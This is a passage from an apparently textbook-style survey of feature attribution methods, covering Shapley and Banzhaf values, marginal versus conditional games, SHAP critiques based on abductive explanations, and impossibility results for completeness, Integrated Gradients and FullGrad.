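For tree ensembles, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, write the game as a weighted sum of terms, each a conjunction of variables and negated variables. A term with weight $w$ and $m$ variables adds $w/2^{m-1}$ to the Banzhaf value of each unnegated variable and subtracts the same amount from that of each negated variable. A similar formula gives Shapley values, and both take linear time. With 127 features, 3 million rows to explain and 5 million background samples,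 their program computed all Shapley values in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the best previous method took 44 minutes.

This speed depends on additivity, since the algorithm handles each term separately and adds the results. Influence can't be computed this way in general, because terms with opposite effects can cancel, but Harder and colleagues identify a case in which it can. If every two terms of an "or" conflict on some variable other than $x$, the influence of $x$ is the sum of $2/2^m$ over the terms that contain $x$ or $\bar x$, where $m$ is the number of variables in the term. In $xyz\vee y\bar z$, for instance, the two terms conflict on $z$, and only the first contains $x$, so the influence of $x$ is $2/8=1/4$. As with the averaging rule, the contributions can be added because the terms conflict on a variable other than $x$.

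## Axioms that hold for the game and fail for the model

The dominating and rectifying mappings ranked the parts of the same lamp differently because they turned the same function into different games. Attributing a single prediction involves a similar choice of how to define the model's output when some features are absent. Shapley's axioms do not restrict this choice.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, by Arne Gevaert and Yvan Saeys, breaks an attribution method into three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to combine the results into one number per feature. The Shapley value determines only the third. The framework also includes methods that don't come from game theory, such as occlusion, which covers part of an image with a plain patch and records the change in output.

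### Three ways to make a feature absent

Let $x$ be the input to explain, $S$ the set of features that count as present, and $\bar S$ the set of absent features. Three games are in common use:

- The single-reference game takes the absent features from a fixed baseline $b$, so $v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})$.
- The marginal game draws the absent features from the data without regard to the present ones, so $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$.
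- The conditional game averages only over inputs that agree with $x$ on the present features, so $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$.

If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional games are identical, because the present features carry no information about the absent ones. The features were independent in all the SHAP examples so far. When features are dependent, the two games differ. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional game, but their KernelSHAP algorithm assumes independence to make the computation manageable, and Gevaert and Saeys classify it as marginal.

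The marginal game is also an average of single-reference games whose baselines are drawn from the data. Since the Shapley value is additive over games, marginal attributions are the average of the single-reference attributions over the same baselines.

The marginal game also leaves open whether to take the values of all absent features from the same record or to draw each one separately, as Datta, Sen and Zick's QII does. Suppose two columns always agree and half the records have a 1 in both. When both features are absent, the AND of the two columns averages 1/2 if their values come from one record and 1/4 if they are drawn separately.

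### A model that reads one of two identical columns

Suppose the bank has two records of whether an applicant has a steady income, one from the application form ($x_1$) and one from a payroll database ($x_2$), and they always agree. Half of all applicants have a steady income. The model returns $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$. For an applicant with a steady income, the three games give the following values and attributions.

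| Game | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference $(0,0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the conditional game, learning that $x_2=1$ reveals that $x_1=1$, so either column alone raises the expected output to 1. The two columns are interchangeable as players, so each gets half the credit. The dummy axiom holds in this game, but it does not apply to $x_2$, because adding $x_2$ can change a coalition's value.

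Each additional copy further reduces the credit given to the column that the model reads. With nine unread copies, the conditional game has ten interchangeable players, so that column gets a tenth of the total.

An unread feature can get credit even if it is only correlated with the feature the model reads, rather than an exact copy of it. Gevaert and Saeys consider the same model with two normally distributed features that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\sigma$. At the input $(0,1)$, the model's output equals its average, so the attributions must sum to zero. Revealing $x_2$ first changes the expected output from 0 to $\sigma$, and revealing $x_1$ then returns it to 0. If $x_1$ is revealed first, neither step changes the expected output. Averaging over the two orders gives $\sigma/2$ for $x_2$ and $-\sigma/2$ for $x_1$. The paper gives the attribution of $x_2$ with the wrong sign,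 but its conclusion that the unread feature gets credit still holds.

### Should an unread feature get credit?

Researchers call this the indirect influence debate. The argument for the conditional result is that $x_2$ is informative about the output, even if only through its correlation with a feature that the model uses. An auditor may want the attribution to reflect this. If a lender's model uses postcode but not ethnicity, an attribution that must be zero for ethnicity cannot reveal that postcode is a proxy for it.

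Another argument is that the marginal game runs the model on inputs that do not occur, while the conditional game uses only inputs that do. The marginal game includes applicants with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, although no such applicants exist. In the car-crash data described earlier, it would include cars recorded as having both no airbag and an airbag that worked.

The difference matters because a model's output on impossible inputs can be arbitrary. The formulas $x_1$ and $2x_1-x_2$ agree for every real applicant. For an applicant with an income, the conditional game gives each column 1/4 under both formulas, but the marginal attributions are 1/2 and 0 under $x_1$ and 1 and $-1/2$ under $2x_1-x_2$. The model's builder could therefore change its marginal attributions without changing any applicant's result.

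The main objection to the conditional result is that people read a nonzero attribution as a sign that the model uses the feature. If the bank deleted the payroll column, no prediction would change. But because the column has a nonzero attribution, a developer looking for the source of an error would waste time on it. The same problem arose with race in the Chicago police score.

"Indirect influence" is also a causal claim, which correlation alone does not justify. Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum call feature relevance "a causal problem" in the title of a 2020 paper. One game in Gevaert and Saeys's framework uses an assumed causal graph and defines $v(S)$ as the expected output after intervening to set the features in $S$ to their values. If the bank copies the form into the payroll column, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and $x_2$ gets 0. If the bank instead fills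 in the form from the payroll column, setting $x_2$ also sets $x_1$, and each gets 1/4. The data are the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge.

Gevaert and Saeys cite Kumar and colleagues, and Sundararajan and Najmi, for the finding that methods that satisfy the same axioms can contradict each other. They also credit Kumar and colleagues, among others, with showing that axioms about games are a poor guide to how a method behaves in practice.

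Gevaert and Saeys do not choose between the marginal and conditional games, and the right choice depends on the question. The marginal game is suited to learning what the model does with its inputs, provided the model behaves sensibly on unusual combinations of them. The conditional game is suited to learning what can be inferred about the output from a feature's value, but a nonzero conditional attribution is not evidence that the model uses the feature.

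### When an axiom carries over to the model

Gevaert and Saeys distinguish pointwise axioms, which concern the game for a given input, from functional axioms, which concern the model. The pointwise dummy axiom requires zero attribution for a player that never changes $v$ by joining a coalition, and the functional version requires it for a feature that the model ignores. (They call these "null" axioms and reserve "dummy" for a stronger condition.) Conditional Shapley values satisfy the pointwise version but violate the functional one.

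The axiom carries over if every feature that the model ignores becomes a player without effect. This means that for every ignored feature $i$ and every coalition $S$,

$$v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S).$$

The single-reference and marginal games meet this condition because a model that does not use $x_i$ gives the same output for every value of $x_i$. The conditional game fails it because fixing $x_i$ can change the distribution of the features the model uses.

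A similar condition applies to a feature that the model simply adds to the rest, so that $f(x)=a(x_i)+h(\text{other features})$. In the marginal game, adding feature $i$ to any coalition raises the value by $a(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[a(X_i)]$, so this is its attribution, and the other features have no bearing on it. In the conditional game they do. For $f=x_1+x_2$ with the normally distributed features above, the attribution of $x_1$ is

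$$x_1+\frac{\sigma}{2}(x_1-x_2).$$

With correlation 1/2 and input $(2,0)$, the attributions are 2.5 and $-0.5$, but the model's two terms are 2 and 0. Conditional Shapley values therefore violate separable linearity whenever features are correlated in this way. The paper miscalculates the game for this model but again correctly concludes that the condition fails.

The symmetry axiom can hold for the game and fail for the model even when features are uncorrelated. The model $x_1+x_2$ is symmetric in its features, but with baseline $(0,1)$ and input $(1,1)$ the single-reference attributions are 1 and 0. The players are not interchangeable because the two features have different baselines. Gevaert and Saeys state that the marginal game respects the renaming of features if all features have the same distribution. That is sufficient if one draws absent features separately, but if one draws them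 jointly, the correlations must match too.

This failure is less serious than it sounds, because Gevaert and Saeys's functional axiom reorders the features of the model and the input but not those of the baseline or data. Reordering the baseline or data too restores the symmetry, just as recoding the baseline along with the model removed the conflict with state symmetry.

| Property | Single reference | Marginal | Conditional |
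|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for a feature the model ignores | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separable linearity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal attributions for features with equal values that the model treats alike | If their baselines are equal | If they are interchangeable in the data | If they are interchangeable in the data |
| Additivity over models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses only inputs that occur | No | No | Yes |

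All three games give attributions that satisfy all of Shapley's axioms, so his uniqueness theorem cannot help anyone choose between them.

### Features that guarantee a prediction

If features were independent, the marginal and conditional games would coincide and a feature that the model ignores would get zero, so there would be no debate over indirect influence. In 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argued that Shapley values can mislead even then, using a standard of comparison from logic.

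An abductive explanation of a prediction is a set of features whose values guarantee that prediction whatever values the other features take, provided no proper subset does the same. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

Take the bank that approves anyone with an income or a clean record, and an applicant with an income but no clean record. The function is OR and the input is $(1,0)$. The income alone guarantees approval, so $\{1\}$ is the only abductive explanation and the record is irrelevant. With all four kinds of applicant equally common, the game is $v(\emptyset)=3/4$, $v(\{1\})=1$, $v(\{2\})=1/2$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$. The SHAP scores are

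$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac38,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\left(-\tfrac14+0\right)=-\tfrac18.$$

The record gets a negative score, although changing it could not have affected this applicant's approval.

One can reply that OR does depend on its second feature, because the record decides the outcome for everyone without an income. The record is therefore not a dummy, and its nonzero score does not violate the dummy axiom. The score of $-1/8$ also has a clear meaning, because someone who learns only that the applicant lacks a clean record should lower their estimate of the chance of approval from 3/4 to 1/2, and this change of $-1/4$ has weight 1/2.

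The example shows a conflict between two notions of relevance. SHAP measures how the expected output changes as one learns the features in different orders, whereas abductive explanations identify which features are needed to guarantee the actual output. Abductive explanations are more useful to an applicant who asks whether to repair her record before applying again, at least while she keeps her income.

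A feature can be relevant in this sense even if changing it alone would not change the outcome. An applicant with both an income and a clean record would still be approved if only one of these features changed. Both are relevant because each is enough to guarantee approval.

### Counterexamples for any number of features

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, prove that such conflicts exist for Boolean functions of any larger size. They assume independent features with uniformly distributed values. For suitable functions and inputs with $n$ features:

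- An irrelevant feature can have a nonzero score, for every $n\ge 3$.
- A relevant feature can score zero, for every odd $n\ge 3$.
- Both can happen together, for every even $n\ge 4$.
- An irrelevant feature can have the largest score in absolute value, for every $n\ge 4$.
- An irrelevant and a relevant feature can have scores of the same sign, for every $n\ge 4$.

Negating the function only reverses the signs of the scores, so each problem also occurs for the opposite prediction.

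The smallest case of their construction for a relevant feature with score zero has three features. Suppose $x_3$ tells the bank which record to check. If $x_3=0$, the bank approves applicants with an income ($x_1=1$), and if $x_3=1$, it approves those with a clean record ($x_2=1$). At the input $(1,1,1)$, the abductive explanations are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, so $x_3$ is relevant. Its contributions to the four coalitions of other features are:

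| Coalition before adding $x_3$ | Value before | Value after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $\{1\}$ | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| $\{2\}$ | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 |
| $\{1,2\}$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two changes have equal weight and cancel, so $x_3$ scores 0, while $x_1$ scores 1/8 and $x_2$ scores 3/8. Létoffé and colleagues cite earlier work that takes a score of zero to mean "no contribution". The example shows that this interpretation is wrong. The dummy axiom does not imply that a feature with a score of zero has no effect.

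An irrelevant feature can have the largest score. Suppose a rule approves an applicant only if $x_4=1$ and exactly one of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 0. It refuses the input $(1,1,1,1)$. Fixing the first three features at 1 guarantees the refusal, and fixing $x_4=1$ never helps to guarantee it, since the rule refuses everyone with $x_4=0$. So $x_4$ is irrelevant, yet its score is $11/64$, or about 0.17, while the other three each score about $-0.12$. Again the function depends on $x_4$, and the positive score correctly indicates that $x_4=1$ makes approval more likely on average, but it would be a mistake to read the ranking as a list of reasons for the refusal.

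The conflict is sharper for a regression model from the same paper. Its output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, the output is $1-6\alpha$ if $x_2=0$ and $1+2\alpha$ if $x_2=1$, for any positive number $\alpha$. At the input $(1,1)$, the game has the values

$$v(\emptyset)=1-\alpha,\quad v(\{1\})=1,\quad v(\{2\})=1+\alpha,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

Revealing $x_1$ first raises the expected output by $\alpha$, and revealing it after $x_2$ lowers it by $\alpha$, so $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ gets the whole score of $\alpha$. Yet $x_1=1$ fixes the output at 1 whatever the value of $x_2$. No axiom fails here either, but few users would expect a feature that determines the output to score 0. Since $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily large, so can the score of the irrelevant feature $x_2$.

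Létoffé and colleagues obtain the same scores from a Lipschitz continuous function, meaning one whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. They also sketch versions that are differentiable any chosen number of times. The problem therefore doesn't come from sudden jumps in the output. But these are existence theorems based on functions built for the purpose, and they don't establish how often the problem arises in models trained in practice.

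### A game that pays only for guarantees

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, the same three researchers, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), propose a repair that keeps the Shapley value. They attribute the misleading scores to the game. They credit Janzing and his co-authors, and Sundararajan and Najmi, with observing that a different game gives different scores, but argue that the alternatives in those papers also produce misleading scores.

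One example for the single-reference game is a function that returns 1 if $x_1=1$ and $2x_2$ otherwise. At the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the coalitions $\emptyset$, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ have values 0, 1, 2 and 1. So $x_1$ receives an attribution of 0 and $x_2$ receives 1, although $x_1=1$ alone guarantees the output of 1.

The repaired game is

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing } x_S \text{ guarantees the prediction,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

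For OR at $(1,0)$, this game assigns 1 to $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ and 0 to the other two coalitions. Adding income raises the value by 1 whether it comes first or second, and adding the record never changes the value, so the scores are 1 and 0. The game resembles the dominating mapping, except that it fixes a coalition's features at their input values instead of allowing any choice of values.

With this game, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Fixing more features never destroys a guarantee, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1, and contributions cannot cancel. If feature $i$ turns some coalition into a guarantee, any minimal guarantee inside the enlarged coalition must contain $i$, which makes $i$ relevant. Conversely, if $i$ belongs to a minimal guarantee, it contributes 1 when it joins the rest of that set.

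The bank's three-feature rule now gives $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ the scores 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. In the four-feature rule, the first three features get 1/3 each and $x_4$ gets 0.

The regression model also requires a threshold for counting two outputs as different. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* uses $\alpha=1/4$ as its main example, with a threshold of 0.5. That is slightly too high, because outputs of 3/2 and 1 would then count as the same, making $x_2$ relevant too. With any positive threshold below 0.5, the repaired scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

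The repaired scores depend only on which inputs give the same output as the explained one, so they work for classes that are not numbers, such as species, and renumbering the classes does not change them. But they lose information about direction, because no score is negative, and about size, because they sum to 1 for every model that is not constant, even one that is nearly constant. For the OR of 20 features at an input where all are 1, each feature alone guarantees the output and scores 1/20. The ordinary SHAP scores at that input sum to less than one millionth, because the model returns 1 on almost every input.

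### Why the repair gives up additivity over models

The repaired scores are still Shapley values, so they are additive over games, but they are not additive over models. Doubling a classifier's output only renames its classes, so $2f$ and $f$ get the same scores. Additivity would require the scores for $2f$ to be twice as large, which is possible only if they are all zero.

The loss also affects sums of classifiers that never both output 1 for the same input. At the input $(1,1)$, the rule $x_1x_2$ outputs 1, and both features are needed to guarantee that output, so income ($x_1$) scores 1/2. The rule $(1-x_1)x_2$ outputs 0, and $x_1=1$ alone guarantees that output, so income scores 1. These scores add up to 3/2, but the sum of the two rules is $x_2$, for which income scores 0.

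No small adjustment could make the repaired scores additive. Averaging the scores over all inputs gives a global attribution that respects both symmetries and assigns zero to dummy features, and the 2015 impossibility theorem shows that no such attribution can be additive.

The repaired scores can also be harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for a class of Boolean circuits on which ordinary SHAP scores take only polynomial time. NP-hard problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm. For a model given as a complete table of inputs and outputs, the repaired scores can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the table.

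The same paper presents a compromise that takes less computation. It replaces the classifier with a function that returns 1 if the classifier's output equals the prediction being explained and 0 otherwise, then runs the ordinary SHAP software on that function. The researchers tested this on six small decision trees from their earlier criticism, with 112 inputs in total. Standard SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of these inputs, and the modified version did so for none.

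That result does not extend to Boolean classifiers. When the classifier outputs 1, the replacement function is the classifier itself, so the feature scores for OR at $(1,0)$ are still $3/8$ and $-1/8$. When the output is 0, the replacement only reverses the signs of the scores, and $x_4$ keeps the largest score in the four-feature example. The compromise helps with misleading results caused by the numbers assigned to classes, which explains its success on those six trees.

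### Credit for coming close to a guarantee

A game that gives credit only to coalitions that guarantee the model's output gives all other coalitions the same value, even if one rules out nearly every change in the output and another rules out none. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) proposed scores that give partial credit.

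These scores use contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that one can change to obtain a different output. Let $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ be all the contrastive explanations of a prediction, and let $w_k$ be the number of inputs that change the output by changing only features in $Y_k$. Fixing any one feature in $Y_k$ rules out all $w_k$ of these inputs. A coalition therefore earns $w_k/n$ for every $Y_k$ with which it shares a feature. Within each $Y_k$ the features are interchangeable, so they divide the amount equally, and the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

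$$\phi_j=\frac1n\sum_{k:\,j\in Y_k}\frac{w_k}{|Y_k|}.$$

The paper's main example has three features. Its contrastive explanations are $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, which cover 1, 4 and 2 inputs respectively. Any two features guarantee the prediction and no single feature does, so the game that counts only whether a set of features guarantees the prediction gives each feature 1/3. The new scores are 5/6, 1/2 and 1. Feature 3 scores highest because it belongs to the two explanations that cover the most inputs.

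Huang and colleagues prove that the new scores are zero for irrelevant features and positive for relevant ones. The scores also satisfy completeness, symmetry, additivity and the dummy axiom, as well as a monotonicity condition under which feature $i$ scores no higher than feature $j$ if every contrastive explanation that contains $i$ also contains $j$. A version based on the Banzhaf value has all these properties except completeness.

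Here too, completeness and additivity hold for the game but not for the model. The scores in the example sum to $7/3$, the value of the full coalition, but two outputs of a classifier that returns only 0 or 1 cannot differ by $7/3$. The proofs use additivity to sum the contributions of the sets $Y_k$ within one model. Additivity over models fails, as before, because doubling a classifier's output leaves its contrastive explanations and their weights unchanged.

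On decision trees, the new scores took less time to compute than SHAP scores, but the comparison used SHAP's general algorithm because its faster algorithm for trees did not support the software that trained the trees. On boosted trees, which combine many small trees, the new scores for one dataset took several hundred thousand times as long as SHAP. The number of contrastive explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. The researchers also estimated the weights from 5,000 samples per explanation instead of counting exactly. If none of those samples showed a change in the output, the estimated weight would be zero, so in practice a relevant feature could still score zero.

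Both repairs treat every combination of feature values as possible. For the bank that stores income twice, only $x_1=1$ then guarantees approval, and the unread column, $x_2$, gets 0. If a guarantee only has to hold for applicants who can exist, $x_2=1$ also guarantees approval, and crediting features for guarantees gives each column 1/2. The debate over indirect influence therefore recurs here as a question about which inputs a guarantee must cover. Huang and colleagues acknowledge dependent features as a limitation and suggest encoding the dependencies as constraints.

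## Contradictions that arise when attributions must add up to the output

The usual form of completeness ties attributions to the model's output, which gives them a unit, unlike the version for scores built from contrastive explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this desirable when people use the output as a number, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums. But completeness conflicts with several other requirements that sound as reasonable, and each conflict can be proved in a few lines.

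### Completeness without a baseline

The simplest version of completeness has no baseline and requires the attributions to sum to the output:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(x,f)=f(x).$$

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that no method can satisfy the dummy axiom and also make attributions sum to the output for every model. Suppose an insurer charges everyone 500 dollars. No feature affects the premium, so the dummy axiom requires every attribution to be zero, and the attributions cannot sum to 500. This one model is enough for the proof, which uses neither additivity nor symmetry.

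A baseline $x'$ removes the contradiction because the attributions must then sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, which is zero for a constant model. A distribution of baselines also removes it, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) handles this case by replacing $f(x')$ with its average over the distribution. One can also report the constant separately, as Lundberg and Lee do with $\phi_0$.

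Completeness without a baseline causes no contradiction if every model in the class returns 0 at some common reference input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines completeness without a baseline and applies it to simplified network layers that are linear functions or products of two linear functions. Both return 0 when the input is 0. Multiplying each input by its derivative and adding the results gives the output of a linear function but twice the output of a product of two linear functions, so the paper halves the gradient for products.

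### A dummy rule that looks only near the input

Taimeskhanov and Garreau state a local version of the dummy axiom. If changing feature $j$ has no effect within a fixed distance $\delta$ of a point, the feature must get zero attribution there, even if it matters elsewhere. They prove that this axiom contradicts completeness with a fixed baseline.

Suppose a bank approves everyone who earns at least \$30,000. The applicant earns \$60,000, the baseline is \$10,000, and $\delta$ is \$5,000. Changing the applicant's income by up to \$5,000 doesn't affect approval, so the local rule gives income an attribution of 0. But the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 for the applicant, and income is the only feature, so completeness requires its attribution to be 1.

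Taimeskhanov and Garreau use a similar step function of two features, which is 1 when $x_1\ge 0$. They claim in their proof that all attributions vanish outside a ball around the origin. This claim is too broad, because the step runs along the whole line $x_1=0$, including outside the ball, but the argument only uses points well beyond the step.

The conflict also arises for continuous functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$ is a standard building block of neural networks. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ with baseline 0, the local rule assigns $x$ an attribution of 0, but completeness requires an attribution of 1.

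*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) avoids the problem with a different local rule, which gives a feature zero if the function does not depend on it anywhere in the box between the baseline and the input. In the bank example, that box includes the \$30,000 threshold, so income can receive credit.

This rule is still stronger than the ordinary dummy axiom. If the bank considers collateral only for incomes above \$100,000, collateral is not a dummy, but the rule requires its attribution to be zero for this applicant. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a single baseline both satisfy the rule because they evaluate the model only inside the box.

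### Equal scores for features that a model treats alike

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that no attribution method can satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom (which they call sensitivity) and strong symmetry together. Strong symmetry requires two features to get equal attributions at every input if swapping them never changes the model's output.

Let $f$ be the sum of two step functions, one equal to 1 when $x_1\ge 0$ and the other equal to 1 when $x_2\ge 0$, and both 0 otherwise. Take the input $(1,-1)$ and the baseline $(-1,-1)$. The first step function rises from 0 to 1 and does not depend on $x_2$, so completeness and the dummy axiom give $x_1$ an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ an attribution of 0. The second is 0 at both points and does not depend on $x_1$, so the same axioms give both features 0. By linearity, the attributions for $f$ are 1 and 0. But $f$ does not change when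 the features are swapped, so strong symmetry requires equal attributions, and completeness makes them 1/2 each, which contradicts the values of 1 and 0.

Integrated Gradients is not complete for step functions. The derivative is zero on both sides of a jump, so the method attributes none of the change in output to any input. Continuity alone does not guarantee completeness. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give the example of Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. They prove completeness for Lipschitz functions that are differentiable at almost every point of the path from baseline to input.

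The contradiction with strong symmetry arises even for linear models. Suppose a bank awards one point for a steady income and one for a clean record, so $f=x_1+x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$. An applicant with a steady income but no clean record scores 1. Completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom assign the whole point to income, but strong symmetry assigns half of it to the clean record.

Dropping any one of the other axioms removes the conflict:

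- Without linearity, one can split the change in output equally among all features that are not dummies.
- Without the dummy axiom, one can split it equally among all features.
- Without completeness, one can use the signed Banzhaf value for features with two values.

The signed Banzhaf value is a global attribution, and for global attributions strong symmetry is the same as feature symmetry. A local attribution also depends on the features' values, which can differ even when the model is symmetric in those features.

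Integrated Gradients satisfies a weaker condition. Two features that the model treats alike must get equal attributions if they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. Their values then stay equal along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the function has the same partial derivative with respect to each feature at every point on the line. For the bank's points, the condition applies to an applicant with both properties but not to one with only an income.

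Lundstrom uses almost the same name, strong symmetry-preserving, for a condition that also swaps the two features' values in the input and the baseline. Under this condition, income's attribution for an applicant with only an income must equal the record's attribution for an applicant with only a clean record. The condition is consistent with the other axioms.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and the dummy axiom are too restrictive and keep only linearity. In their two-feature example, the attribution of $x_1$ is the average output when $x_1$ keeps its value and $x_2$ varies uniformly between 0 and 1. For the insurer that charges everyone 500 dollars, each feature would get 500. Dropping both axioms is a drastic way to avoid these contradictions, since a baseline, a dummy rule that covers the whole box and a weaker symmetry condition avoid them too.

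### Scores that depend only on the local linear piece

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each one. Within a region $U$, it computes $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, where $w$ contains $d$ weights and $b$ is a single offset. A saliency map gives one attribution for each of the $d$ inputs.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that a saliency map cannot in general have both of these properties:

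- **Weak dependence:** Within each region, the map is constant and depends only on that region's $w$ and $b$.
- **Completeness:** A single function $\psi$ recovers the output of every model from the map and the input, so that $\psi(S(x),x)=f(x)$. With a baseline, $\psi$ also receives the baseline and its map, and must recover $f(x)-f(x')$.

If completeness means that the attributions sum to the output or to its change from the baseline, it contradicts weak dependence. Weak dependence makes the sum constant within a region, but the output varies there unless $w=0$. Srinivas and Fleuret's definition of completeness is more lenient. For example, if $b=0$, the map $S=w$ satisfies it because $\psi$ can compute the output, $w\cdot x$.

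Their proof counts parameters. A linear piece has $d+1$ parameters and a map has only $d$ scores, so they infer that two different pieces, $(w,b)$ and $(w',b')$, must share a map. Then $\psi$ returns the same number for both at every point of the region, and

$$w\cdot x+b=w'\cdot x+b'\quad\text{for all }x\in U.$$

This is possible only if $w=w'$ and $b=b'$, a contradiction.

The inference from the number of parameters requires an assumption the paper does not state. Two real numbers can be encoded as one by interleaving their digits, so that $w=0.12$ and $b=0.34$ become $0.1324$. Similar codes exist for all real numbers and every $d$. A score that uses such a code satisfies both definitions, so the proposition is false without some regularity condition.

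If the scores vary continuously with $w$ and $b$, a standard theorem of topology guarantees that two different pieces share a map. Continuity is a mild requirement, since a score that jumps erratically when a weight changes slightly would be impossible to interpret.

Srinivas and Fleuret note two exceptions. In a ReLU network without bias terms, every offset is zero, so $d$ numbers are enough. With a baseline, the offsets also cancel if the input and the baseline lie on the same piece.

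Integrated Gradients is complete and therefore violates weak dependence. In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, the function is $x_1+3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are above 1. With baseline $(0,0)$, the attributions are $(2.5,3.5)$ at $(1.5,1.5)$, $(4,4)$ at $(2,2)$ and $(10,6)$ at $(4,4)$. All three points lie on the same linear piece, where the output is more sensitive to $x_1$, yet $x_2$ receives the larger attribution at the first point and $x_1$ at the last.

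These attributions correctly describe how the output rose from the baseline, although Srinivas and Fleuret call them counterintuitive. On the way to $(4,4)$, $x_1$ added 1 over its first unit and 3 over each of the next three, for a total of 10. The gradient is better for finding the effect of a small change at $(4,4)$.

### Gradients for the bias terms

Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the contradiction by also attributing the output to the network's bias terms, the constants that its neurons add to their inputs. A ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(kx)=kf(x)$ for every $k>0$. Differentiating with respect to $k$ at $k=1$ gives $f(x)=\nabla_x f\cdot x$. A bias works like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so for a network with biases $\mathbf b$ the same identity becomes

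$$f(x;\mathbf b)=\nabla_x f\cdot x+\nabla_{\mathbf b} f\cdot \mathbf b.$$

The full gradients consist of the input gradient and the product of each bias and its gradient. They are constant on each linear piece and, together with the input, recover the output exactly.

The function $a-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-x)$ with $a=b=1$ outputs 1 at $x=2$, and the full-gradient method credits all of it to $a$ and nothing to $x$ or $b$. At $x=\tfrac12$, the contributions of $x$, $a$ and $b$ are $\tfrac12$, 1 and $-1$, which sum to the output of $\tfrac12$. The method also avoids a contradiction for a constant model, because it credits the output to a bias and gives every feature zero.

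Adding one number for the total bias contribution is enough to avoid the counting argument, because the bias contributions always sum to the offset of the local piece. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses such a term alongside gradient times input.

The credit each bias receives depends on how the network is built. For example, $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ compute the same function. At $x=2$, the credit goes to the bias inside the ReLU in the first formula and to the bias outside it in the second. This violates Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of implementation invariance, which requires networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions.

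*LibraGrad* (2024) proves that decomposing the output into gradient times input plus a bias term is exact for functions that are linear plus a constant near the input, and that composing or adding such functions preserves this. The result covers classical convolutional networks. Srinivas and Fleuret extend the decomposition to any nonlinearity by treating the remainder after gradient times input as an implicit bias. For $x^2$, gradient times input is $2x^2$, so the implicit bias is $-x^2$. Completeness then holds by definition, but the implicit bias explains little because it changes with the input.

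Srinivas and Fleuret produce a picture by converting the bias terms of convolutional layers into maps the size of the image and adding them to the input map, after taking absolute values and rescaling. They acknowledge that the combined map, which they call FullGrad, is again a saliency map, so their impossibility result applies to it.

Sarpong and Commey state that FullGrad attributions sum exactly to $f(x)$. But their formula adds the total bias contribution to every feature's score, so the sum counts that contribution $d$ times. Dividing the contribution among the features would correct the sum but bring back the first contradiction, because it would also divide a constant model's output among its features.

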